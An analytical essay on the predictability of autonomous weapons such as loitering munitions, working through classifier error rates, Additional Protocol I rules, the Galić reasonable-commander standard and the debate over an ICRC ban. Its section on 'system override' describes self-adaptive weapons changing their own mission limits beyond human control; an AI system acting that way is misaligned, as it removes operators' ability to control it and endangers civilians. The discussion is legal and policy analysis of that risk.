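# Predictability of autonomous weapons and the limits they may not override

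## What it means for an autonomous weapon to be predictable

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, detects incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluates the threat, tracks it and fires without operator input during the engagement. It fires at objects that are military by nature, mostly where there are no civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

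A state that fires an ordinary guided missile picks the target and relies on the missile to reach it. An autonomous weapon also determines which particular object is hit. The state that activates it (the deploying state) is still legally responsible for the result, and therefore has to judge in advance how the weapon will behave.

Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ less than the long diplomatic argument over them suggests. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both describe weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention; the draft of 5 June 2026 from the UN expert group on these weapons adds "identify". The US definition expressly includes supervised weapons that an operator can stop, provided they can select and engage targets without further input. In 2023 the department changed "human operator" to "operator",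 and *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* interprets this as leaving room for non-human operators. That reading seems strained because, as Sari notes, the same directive defines an operator as a person.

### From activation to impact

In a hypothetical case, an army unit launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The operator sets it to strike armoured vehicles in an area 10 km by 10 km for one hour. It carries a camera and a classifier, software that sorts objects in the camera's images into categories. It can attack only once, because the attack destroys it. The target type, area, duration and number of engagements are its mission parameters, the limits that people set for this one use.

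After launch, the munition flies a search pattern over its 100 square kilometres. Its software detects objects in the image that need closer examination, such as something warm and about the size of a vehicle. The classifier then scores how well each object fits the profile of an armoured vehicle, and any score above a threshold counts as a match. If there are several matches, a rule selects one, such as the nearest or the highest-scoring. The munition then dives and its warhead detonates.

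All the human decisions come before the first of these steps. In conventional targeting under NATO doctrine, Sari explains, people narrow down a pool of possible targets through many successive filters: political guidance on which sets of targets may be attacked, intelligence on each candidate, legal validation, and formal approval. Before firing, the crew must also positively identify the object in front of them as the approved target. For the munition, a match replaces both validation and approval. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes on radar signals, already works this way. It compares the emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures and attacks whatever matches, with no further human confirmation.

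The last human decision therefore concerns a category, a place and a period of time, not the particular vehicle attacked. Sari concludes that target selection is not fully automated even in a truly autonomous weapon, since people chose the category. That is right, but prediction is still difficult because the operator has approved an attack on an object they have not seen and that may not yet be in the area.

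Some weapons with sophisticated guidance do not raise this problem because they do not select their own targets. Examples are a missile that flies to fixed coordinates and an anti-radar missile fired at one known radar. The draft of June 2026 likewise excludes systems for which the attacking personnel have determined the specific target or group of targets. At the other extreme, a weapon that ran the whole targeting process by itself would need something close to an intelligence headquarters on board, which Sari does not regard as realistic at present. The cases that matter are weapons between these extremes, such as loitering munitions.

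### Performance, behaviour and effects

People who call a weapon predictable may mean any of three things, and good evidence for one can be almost useless as evidence for another.

The narrowest sense of predictability is technical performance, meaning how the components perform on a known set of inputs. Suppose that in trials of a hypothetical munition, the classifier accepts 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles as targets and wrongly accepts 2 of every 100 civilian ones. These rates are respectable and might stay steady from one trial to the next.

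Behaviour in a particular environment is another matter, because it depends on what is there. Say the area holds 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones, that each is equally likely to be the next to pass under the camera, and that the munition attacks the first match. The chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is then

(200 × 0.02) / (200 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.95) = 4 / 13.5,

or about 30%. Now let eight of the armoured vehicles drive away before launch. The calculation becomes 4 / 5.9, and the chance rises to about 68%. The classifier has not changed at all, and its trial results are as true as they were, but a commander who took "2 in 100" as a forecast of what would happen that afternoon would be badly wrong.

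A weapon's effects on the ground can be a surprise even when it performs and behaves as expected. The munition may find a real tank, classify it correctly and hit it squarely while a family shelters behind the wall beside it. Much of the legal concern is about these effects. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that the ICRC recommends a ban on autonomous weapons designed so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

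### Reliability and understandability

That ICRC phrase pairs understanding with prediction, and much of the policy debate conflates the two, often along with reliability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) is the standard attempt to distinguish them. It was published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous body within the UN. Holland Michel starts from two demands on military AI: it should do what people expect of it (predictability), and it should do so for intelligible reasons (understandability). He treats each as a matter of degree, and asks what level is appropriate in a given use and how anyone could assure it. He examines both before, during and after a system's use.

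Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs its function under stated conditions. A weapon can have either reliability or predictability without the other. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) ties predictability to the question "what will the system do?" and notes that a failure can be predictable. If the munition's camera fails in every heavy rainstorm, the munition is unreliable in rain, but a commander who knows this can wait for the weather to clear. A system that is reliable but unpredictable is more troubling. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which concerns language models that advise commanders rather than weapons, describes a "predictability problem" in which people struggle to anticipate what a system will do in use even though it is working as designed. The munition has a similar problem, because even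 when every part works, it will attack whichever match comes first, and the operator does not know which that will be.

Understandability is the degree to which people can grasp how and why the weapon behaves as it does. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, argues in a podcast that users need a sufficient understanding of a system because without it they lose predictability. This is a sound practical warning, but understanding and predictability are less closely linked than it suggests. After thousands of passes over the same training range, an engineer may be able to forecast a classifier's error rate there quite well without knowing which features of an image drive its score. But the engineer would have no reason to expect the same rate over a different landscape. Conversely, everyone can understand a rule such as "attack the strongest radar signal", but knowing it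 does little to help the operator predict where the warhead will land if the enemy controls which radars are switched on.

### Patterns and single engagements

Go back to the area with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones. If an army launched a hundred such munitions, each into an area like that one, and every one of them found something to attack, it could expect about 70 to hit armoured vehicles. The usual formula for random variation puts the count between roughly 61 and 79 in nineteen cases out of twenty. That is a fairly tight prediction of a pattern. About any single launch the army knows only that the odds are seven to three. (Even the tight prediction is generous, since it treats the hundred errors as independent, and a hundred copies of the same software share the same weaknesses.)

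*Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2), a 2017 UK Ministry of Defence manual that was once British doctrine, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. According to the manual, an automated system follows predefined rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict its output, while an autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses among courses of action. The manual states that an autonomous aircraft's overall activity will be predictable but that its "individual actions may not be".

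The British defence ministry's manual is not quite an official admission that autonomous weapons are unpredictable in individual attacks. It concerns unmanned aircraft, and it excludes from that term anything built mainly to deliver a warhead and not to return, which rules out loitering munitions. The ministry also set a very high bar for autonomy, saying that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that Britain had no intention of developing them. In 2018, by Sari's account, the United Kingdom maintained that a system like Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller specifies but does not select them by its own reasoning. On this view, a munition that matches images against a profile would presumably count as automated, and hence as predictable.

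I think the British scheme, like any scheme of its kind, goes wrong because knowing the rules lets a person predict the output only for a known input. The munition's operator does not know which vehicles will pass under the camera, in what order, or in what light. With a trained classifier, there may not even be a set of rules that a person could read. Much simpler weapons also have a predictable overall pattern but unpredictable single actions, a combination the ministry attributed only to future machines.

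The ministry's web page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2) lists the manual as withdrawn and replaced by *UK Air Power* (JDP 0-30). The definition is good evidence of what British doctrine accepted in 2017, but the manual is no longer a source for current policy.

An operator does not need to know which vehicle a munition will strike if they would have been content to attack any vehicle it could strike. Over a stretch of desert that holds only a tank battalion, the operator cannot predict which vehicle the munition will hit but can be fairly confident that it will be an acceptable target. Over a market town, the operator can predict neither which vehicle it will hit nor whether that vehicle will be an acceptable target.

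### Two senses of "override"

The debate uses "override" for two nearly opposite events. In a human override, a person stops or redirects the weapon after activation. The US directive uses the word in this sense when it refers to weapons designed to let operators override their operation. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) interprets the directive as providing for this when a weapon fails to complete its engagements within the time the operator intended. In the invented case, the operator sees a column of refugees on the road at minute 40 and sends an abort signal.

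In a system override, the weapon acts against a limit that people programmed into it. For example, a munition limited to 60 minutes of searching may continue into minute 61, or it may leave its assigned area. The cause may be an ordinary fault, such as a faulty clock or a wrong position fix, or it may be self-modification, where the weapon changes its mission parameters or decision functions without a human decision. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that self-adaptive systems may alter their operating parameters beyond what people can monitor or control. This risk depends on the design, since a munition whose software stays fixed after launch has no obvious way to rewrite its own limits.

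Neither sense covers what is perhaps the most likely mishap. Suppose the munition hits a tractor within its permitted area and hour because the classifier scored the tractor as an armoured vehicle. This is an unintended engagement, the use of force against something the operator did not mean to attack. Even a perfect guarantee against system override would not prevent it, because the munition stayed within every limit as its software assessed them.

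### Certain of what, and on whose word

Some people who work on these weapons doubt that it is useful to require predictability. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that the requirements are open to interpretation, questions what "predictability" requires, and concludes that focusing on it is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. The criticism is fair when the word is used without further detail. Calling a weapon predictable means little unless the claim specifies what can be predicted, with how much certainty, in which conditions, and on whose evidence.

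The state might be certain that the munition will stop at sixty minutes, that it will attack only armoured vehicles, or that no civilian will die. A timer can largely ensure the first, while the last depends on who is nearby. On the degree of certainty, the Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". It expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging anything. The standard is candid about accepting some risk, but the phrase does not specify a number.

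An autonomous weapon's predictability depends heavily on the conditions in which it is used. The *Spotlight Session* accepts that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable in a narrow range of lawful behaviours. This implies that they can be quite predictable within a small enough operating envelope, the range of conditions for which designers built and tested the weapon. A test result from a dry range in June applies only to such conditions until someone shows that it also holds in a muddy valley in November, against an enemy who has started to put farm machinery next to his tanks.

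Evidence that a weapon is predictable may come from the manufacturer, the military's own testers or an outside party, and these differ in what they can examine and what they would like to find. A common measure would help, but none existed when Holland Michel's study appeared in September 2020. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release for the study, described a lack of clarity about how to measure or enforce appropriate thresholds. *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists the study's proposals, which include a shared taxonomy and standardized metrics for grading predictability and understandability. Without such metrics, two states can each call a munition predictable based on tests that nobody can compare.

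## How much certainty the law of war requires

No treaty sets a numerical threshold for deciding whether a commander may launch a munition that has a 30% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict, and its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the core of these rules also binds states as customary law.

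Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker could know when deciding to attack, so an attack that ends badly may still have been lawful. With an autonomous weapon, the attacker has to decide before the weapon has found a target.

### Attacks that nobody can aim

Article 51(4) of the protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets this test, but a farm lorry does so only while the enemy is using it for military purposes.

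The fullest application of these rules to autonomous weapons is the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first issued in October 2025. It distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. To avoid being unlawful in itself, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. This is a demanding version of the test, because a munition that works well in a desert but badly in a town would fail it if its makers expected armies to use it in towns.

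A weapon that passes the legal test can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon sent against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. A loitering munition used in an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones closely resembles that example. The same munition used in a desert that holds only a tank battalion does not.

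An attacker must know what, besides the intended targets, could set the weapon off. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon without knowing this is an indiscriminate attack, whatever the weapon hits. Otherwise, commanders would have a better defence the less they asked about a weapon. This requires knowing how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, how the weapon can go wrong, and how it reacts to enemy deception. The ICRC compares this to precision-guided bombs, whose users need to know that smoke can block a laser and that false signals can mislead satellite guidance.

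### What "expected" harm means

The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack, even on a military objective, if it "may be expected to cause" civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so if a commander has good reason to expect an empty road and a bus appears, the deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful.

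The ICRC's approach requires every possible strike to be proportionate, wherever and whenever it happens during the weapon's period of activity. Reading "expected" harm as an average over possible outcomes could permit launches that this approach rules out. Suppose that nine in ten strikes by some munition would harm no civilians and the tenth would hit a tank beside a crowded bus and kill thirty people. The average is three deaths per launch, which a commander might think proportionate to the loss of a tank, although no strike would actually kill three people. On the ICRC's approach, the strike beside the bus rules out the launch unless the commander can confine the munition to places where such a strike could not happen.

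States dispute how far an attacker may combine the military advantage of several strikes when weighing it against civilian harm. Several, including the United Kingdom and the United States, assess the advantage from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes serve a single larger objective. For example, an army that sends several loitering munitions against the radars of one air-defence system may count what each strike contributes to defeating that system. If the strikes share no such objective, the ICRC would have the army justify each one separately.

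### Verifying a target that nobody has seen

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, military as well as humanitarian.

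Sari recounts that one ICRC draft was stricter and would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives. The British delegation objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the Belgian delegation explained that the duty should concern the means used, not the result. The conference agreed, so a commander who does everything feasible to verify a target and still hits a civilian has not broken this rule. This is one reason the rule specifies no error rate.

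The ICRC holds that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. It reasons that because nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, people must judge at activation every strike that could follow, and must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes before each strike. It supports this by analogy with mines, since the relevant treaty applies several rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

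Sari argues that this cannot work, because verification concerns the particular object about to be attacked. He divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is in law a military objective, and confirming that the object in front of the weapon is the one assessed. Before launch, the munition's operator can decide that armoured vehicles are military objectives, but cannot confirm anything about a vehicle the munition has not yet found. Sari's argument is supported on this point by the *Dragomir Milošević* case, which also concerned Sarajevo. The appeal judges refused to let the general character of a zone justify attacks within it.

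Sari then argues against the ICRC that if only people may make the legal assessments, and nobody can complete one of them before launch, every use of an autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it proposes to ban only some of these weapons. Sari himself thinks software may perform any part of verification that it can perform well enough. But where people could feasibly do the job with more confidence, he adds, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal.

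The ICRC has a stronger reply than Sari acknowledges. If a commander confines a weapon to a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships, the commander can make the whole judgement in advance, because checking each ship would not change it. The ICRC recommends limits on area, duration and target type to create such conditions. Its argument is much weaker for a munition over mixed military and civilian traffic, but the ICRC would not permit that launch anyway.

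Both views require the operator to make predictions. The ICRC holds that the operator must foresee everything the weapon might encounter. Sari holds that the operator must foresee how well the weapon will distinguish between the things it encounters, and that someone must also arrange for the duties that arise after launch. He sees three ways to do this. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which is slow; make the assessment itself, which current systems cannot do for proportionality; or break off the attack when it detects a risk to civilians, which severely limits its military usefulness.

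### The reasonable commander

Courts have defined the required certainty by reference to a hypothetical person instead of a number. The best-known formulation is in the trial judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, and the prosecution accused him of a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians.

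To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges imagined "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position who made sensible use of the facts at hand, and asked whether that person could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They also held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, in the circumstances and on the information available, that the person is a combatant.

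The standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it also prevents them from relying on whatever they happened to believe. In the munition case, suppose the commander's staff have both the trial report on the classifier and a drone survey of the traffic. A reasonably well-informed person would combine the two and arrive at the 30% risk. A commander who read only the trial report would have made poor use of the available information. If nobody had counted the traffic, the case would be harder to decide and would depend on whether a count was feasible.

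*Galić* was about snipers and artillery crews, whose weapons behaved in ways any officer understood. Applying the standard to a trained classifier requires deciding how much a reasonable commander should know about software, which the judges did not have to consider. Few officers could assess a classifier themselves, so most would have to rely on engineers and testers. That reliance seems reasonable only if their advice covers the place and conditions of the planned attack.

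### "Reasonable certainty" about a class of targets

Armed forces need a more specific standard than that of a reasonable person, and many have adopted "reasonable certainty". NATO doctrine uses the phrase to define positive identification, the last check before firing. Observation must provide reasonable certainty that a specific object at a specific place is a valid military objective. French and Spanish manuals also use the phrase. According to Sari's survey, the United States requires an honest and genuine belief held in good faith, and excludes attacks based on "mere speculation". Norway requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, and the United Kingdom gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". One of the strictest standards appears in a 1987 ICRC commentary, under which attackers should seek more information even when doubt is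 slight. Sari describes this standard as widely rejected because wartime intelligence is rarely complete.

None of these manuals gives a figure, so any conversion into percentages is rough, but it shows how much depends on the wording. When the munition has a 70% chance of hitting an armoured vehicle, it satisfies "more likely than not" but plainly fails "slight doubt", and 70% is hard to call reasonable certainty. After eight of the ten armoured vehicles have driven away, the chance falls to 32%, and the munition fails even the Norwegian test.

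Reasonable certainty works well as a standard for a known target. A crew watching a vehicle can judge whether they are reasonably certain from its shape, its markings, what is around it and what it did in the last ten minutes. When the standard is applied to a class of targets, it can mean very different things. An operator may be entirely certain that armoured vehicles are military objectives, but that is almost no evidence of what the munition will hit. In Sari's example, knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class does not establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry.

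A more useful version would require reasonable certainty that whatever the munition accepts as a match will really belong to the class. That is a claim about the classifier and the surroundings together, and a commander can put a number on it. Suppose an army decided that reasonable certainty meant 95%. With 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones in the area, and a classifier that recognises 95% of the armoured vehicles, the highest acceptable rate of false matches, *f*, satisfies

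200*f* / (200*f* + 10 × 0.95) = 0.05,

which gives *f* = 0.0025, or 1 civilian vehicle in 400. The classifier in the example wrongly accepts 1 in 50. If only two armoured vehicles remained, it would have to wrongly accept no more than 1 in 2,000. An army could also meet the standard by launching only where there were far fewer civilian vehicles.

How well the phrase carries over also depends on what the weapon detects. The radar-homing Harpy recognises a target by its hostile air-defence signal, which is also what makes it a target. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from learned visual features. Those features are only a proxy for the legally relevant ones, and a decoy or an unusual tractor may share them.

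Sari doubts that the law sets a fixed threshold. He thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm a mistake would do. This is sensible advice for a person deciding about one target, but someone must choose a munition's threshold score before launch, and that choice determines how the weapon treats doubt. Under the protocol, when there is doubt, a person is presumed to be a civilian and an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed to be civilian. A weapon that does not fire below the chosen score applies this presumption only as well as the score reflects real doubt.

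Engineers have considered giving commanders a "dial" to set the trade-off between missing real targets and identifying false ones. Bryan Jack, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, reports the idea from a May 2025 symposium in *The Law and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), published by the Lieber Institute. A dial would at least make the choice visible, but commanders would have to explain their setting afterwards without a legal rule to show that it was right.

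### Whether to ban unpredictable weapons by name

The ICRC recommends that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons by treaty. As early as 2021, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* listed a ban on "unpredictable" systems first among the ICRC's proposals. The ICRC argues that these weapons are already unlawful because attackers must direct their attacks and limit the effects, and nobody can limit effects that they cannot anticipate. It describes using such a weapon as "tantamount to blind firing".

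The ICRC argues that a new treaty is needed, even against something already unlawful, because states disagree about what the existing rules imply for autonomous weapons, and an agreed text would settle this before armies come to depend on them. It cites landmines. States restricted them in 1980, found the restrictions inadequate and tightened them in 1996. Most states then banned anti-personnel mines outright in 1997, after the mines had already done damage. By contrast, states banned blinding lasers before anyone used them widely. In its *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026), the ICRC asked states to begin negotiating a binding treaty in 2027.

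The ICRC pushes its argument too far in places. It argues that because people can predict the behaviour of complex swarms only as a probability distribution, such machine-learning weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. But gunners also predict where shells will land as a distribution, and that does not make artillery unlawful. The distribution needs only to be well known and narrow enough for the place. The ICRC's demand that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law is also too strict if taken literally. A weapon that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 36% chance of making fifty strikes without a mistake. Elsewhere the ICRC asks only that users be "reasonably satisfied" and account for reasonably foreseeable changes, which is closer to what the law requires of other attackers.

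The opposing position is that existing law suffices. Jack traces it through US statements in 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2023 that the law of armed conflict already provides the framework for these weapons. Russia has taken a similar position. The United Kingdom argued in 2019 that nobody had produced clear empirical evidence that existing regulation was inadequate. The strongest version of the argument is that the law already prohibits any weapon nobody can direct, whatever its technology, and that weapons armies can direct well enough should remain available. On this view, a separate ban would add a vague word, "unpredictable", whose threshold states would dispute as they now dispute the general rules. States that took the ban seriously might also give up weapons that would have spared civilians.

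Jack accepts that future autonomous weapons will be imperfect but denies that this calls for new law. He is right that imperfection alone does not show a need for new law, because the protocol requires feasible precautions, not perfect results. His evidence that current law is working is much weaker. He writes that states have generally used such weapons without breaking the law, but he supports this mainly with a list of weapons and conflicts and does not examine what the weapons hit. One item on the list, Israel's Gospel, recommends targets to people and may not be an autonomous weapon. Mines also support his argument less than he suggests, because although no ban on them binds every state, most states concluded that general rules and restrictions were not enough.

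The two sides agree more on the law than on what to do about it. Both hold that using a weapon nobody can direct is illegal. The ICRC doubts that each army, judging its own weapons in private, will recognise when it has one, and a treaty that only repeated the word "unpredictable" would not solve that problem. The ICRC's more concrete proposals, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians, would be easier to apply because an officer can check them on a map.

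### The comparison with human attackers

Some lawyers object that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard of predictability that no soldier meets. A commander who sends a platoon into a village cannot predict which windows the soldiers will fire at. Soldiers get tired and frightened, misread what they see, and sometimes take revenge, yet nobody proposes to ban infantry as unpredictable. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) makes the related argument that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require human judgement to carry it out, and that autonomous systems may one day do it as well as people or better. The United States also argues that such weapons could make forces more aware of civilians and reduce the need to fire quickly in self-defence.

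This is the best argument against treating unpredictability as a defect peculiar to machines, but it leaves out how the law deals with unpredictable soldiers. Under the British military manual, responsibility for precautions runs from commanders-in-chief down to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". When a commander cannot foresee whom a soldier will shoot, the soldier has a legal duty to check and may be prosecuted for ignoring that duty. A munition has no legal duties, so if it replaces the soldier, the people who launch it have to make up for the missing check with what they know beforehand.

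With the right figures, a defender of autonomous weapons could make a powerful argument that civilians care about staying alive, not about who had a duty to check. If a munition made half as many mistakes as a platoon in the same village, insisting on the platoon would lead to more deaths. Those figures do not exist, and none of the technical experts at Jack's symposium would specify what accuracy to expect of these weapons, even ten to fifteen years ahead. Any comparison would also have to include the worst case, because a flaw in a classifier, unlike one frightened soldier's bad decision, is repeated in every copy an army launches.

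Armies have a duty to choose means of attack that minimise civilian harm, so the relevant comparison is between an autonomous weapon and the other feasible ways of carrying out the same attack, not between the weapon and the average soldier. The ICRC argues that if the army could instead have used a drone whose operator would see the tractor and hold fire, the rules on precautions may oblige it to do so. An autonomous weapon could therefore be the wrong choice for a particular attack even if it would put civilians at less risk than infantry would.

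### When nobody meant it

Suppose the munition kills a farmer after classifying his tractor as an armoured vehicle. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces. One of them launched the munition, so the state cannot disown the strike as the act of a machine. The expert group's draft of 5 June 2026 would confirm this by stating that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines".

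But the state is responsible only if it broke a rule, and the rules on precautions and proportionality concern what people did and what they expected. If a sound component failed in a way no feasible test would have revealed, and everyone had taken proper care, there may be no breach and no duty to compensate the farmer's family. The same is true when a fin breaks on an ordinary missile. If instead the staff had the error rate and the traffic count but never combined them, the state has probably failed to take a feasible precaution, even though nobody intended harm.

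Criminal guilt requires more, because the protocol makes attacking civilians a grave breach only when it is done "wilfully". The *Galić* judges accepted that this word covers recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will, but not ordinary negligence. An officer who launched the munition knowing it had a 30% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle might well be reckless, while one who never thought about the traffic seems merely negligent. However, the judgment also allows proof that the attacker "should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, which sounds like negligence. The ICTY's own digest of the case mentions only actual awareness.

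A reckless officer might still escape conviction at the International Criminal Court. The Case Matrix Network, a legal resource on international crimes, suggests that recklessness may not be enough under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. Its comment concerns attacks on protected buildings, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on civilians.

Critics of autonomous weapons use the term "accountability gap" for cases in which civilians die and nobody is guilty. The gap is most plausible where a weapon alters its own decision functions while in service. The engineer did not foresee the particular change, the official who approved the weapon never saw it, and the operator relied on them both. A prosecutor would struggle to show that any of them accepted the risk of the resulting deaths. The state has a weaker defence than its officers, because it chose to field a weapon whose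 later behaviour it knew it could not foresee. If the ICRC is right about blind firing, the state violated the law by making that choice.

Defenders of existing law can fairly say that war has always involved accidents for which nobody was to blame. With autonomous weapons, the number of such accidents becomes roughly predictable. Suppose an army launched a thousand munitions over ground so nearly empty of civilians that each launch carried a 1% risk of striking a wrong target. It could expect about ten such strikes, even though a reasonable commander might have approved every launch. International humanitarian law has no general rule requiring a state to pay for those strikes if nobody broke the law. A state could still commit to paying, and it could roughly estimate the cost before the first launch.

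## Why a weapon may not do what its operator intended

An army's estimate that 1% of its launches will strike a wrong target is only as good as its understanding of what causes those strikes, which sometimes happen without any malfunction in the weapon. Fog may make some errors more common without affecting others, and an enemy who studies the weapon can cause errors that never occurred in trials.

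### Instructions that miss the intent

Suppose the operator of a loitering munition wants to stop an enemy battalion from reaching a bridge. The munition receives a target type, an area and a time limit, and anything else the operator intended has no effect after launch. If the target type is "armoured vehicles", the munition can follow its instructions exactly and still strike an armoured ambulance, a burnt-out hull from last week's fighting, a captured vehicle that the operator's own side now drives, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

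Adding exceptions to a munition's instructions is of limited help, because the munition can apply an exception only if its sensors can detect what the exception refers to. A camera cannot directly detect that a crew wants to surrender. It can detect the emblem on an ambulance, but this requires additional recognition software, which makes its own errors.

A word in the operator's instruction may also mean something different in the weapon's software. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on footage of tanks, troop carriers, cars and vans from military recording campaigns in France and Norway. To evaluate detectors that had learned from civilian pictures, the study merged them into one class, "vehicle". This was reasonable for an experiment, and the paper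 notes that a human operator would still have to judge how threatening each detected vehicle was. A munition that used the same class, with nobody to make that judgement, would treat a family car and a T-72 tank alike.

### Rare targets among ordinary traffic

With 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones in its area, the munition had a 30% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. If there are 990 other vehicles instead of 200, the expected numbers of flags from the same classifier, which detects 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of others, are

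10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct, and 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 wrong,

so the share of correct flags is 9.5 / 29.3, or about one in three. The 95% applies only to armoured vehicles, which are now one vehicle in a hundred.

For the same reason, small changes in the false-flag rate matter more than large changes in the detection rate, so a manufacturer who advertises only the detection rate leaves out the more important number. If bad weather cut detection from 95% to 60% and changed nothing else, the share of correct flags would fall from 32% to 23%. If the weather instead raised the false-flag rate from 2% to 4% and left detection at 95%, the share would fall to 19%.

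Requiring the munition to flag a vehicle on two looks before attacking would reduce wrong flags, but how much depends on whether the second look repeats the first one's errors. If the errors were independent, about 9 correct flags and 0.4 wrong ones would remain, and 96% of the flags would be right. But a tractor that resembles an armoured vehicle on the first look will probably resemble one on the second. If the second look repeated 80% of the wrong flags, the share of correct flags would rise only to 36%. Using software that works differently for the second look might do better. One technologist at the May 2025 symposium that the Lieber Institute wrote about described research on competing algorithms, one that recognises targets and another designed to avoid harming civilians. Such a pair would help to the extent that the two algorithms fail on different vehicles.

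### Conditions unlike the training data

The figures of 95% and 2% are reliable only for images like those in the trials. Training a classifier means adjusting a large mathematical function until its outputs match the labels on a set of example images. This process does not determine what the function will output for different kinds of images. *YOLOatr* (2025) explains that the same type of target can look different in infrared depending on the weather, time of day, sensor calibration or angle of view.

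Holland Michel's central argument in *Known Unknowns* (2021), an early UNIDIR study, was that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in war as they did in testing, and that they will fail in ways "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". UNIDIR quoted him in its announcement of the study as calling their failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". More recent experiments support "wide" and "inevitable", but "unforeseeable" now looks too strong, because engineers can predict that a detector will do worse on camouflaged vehicles, and sometimes roughly how much worse, though not which vehicle it will get wrong.

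The camouflage figures come from *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), by Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of whom work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, a measure out of 100 that reflects how well a detector finds, locates and names objects. It is not the percentage of vehicles the detector gets right. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles of seven of those types, and 56.8 on 303 photographs of the same seven types under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage.

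The vehicles in those photographs were mostly close and plainly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The result is therefore more relevant to friendly fire than to danger to civilians, since the seven types include both the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90. The test set was small, and the team tried only one detector. To improve the score, they also used image-generating AI to add camouflage to the training photographs. This raised it to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the drop that camouflage had caused.

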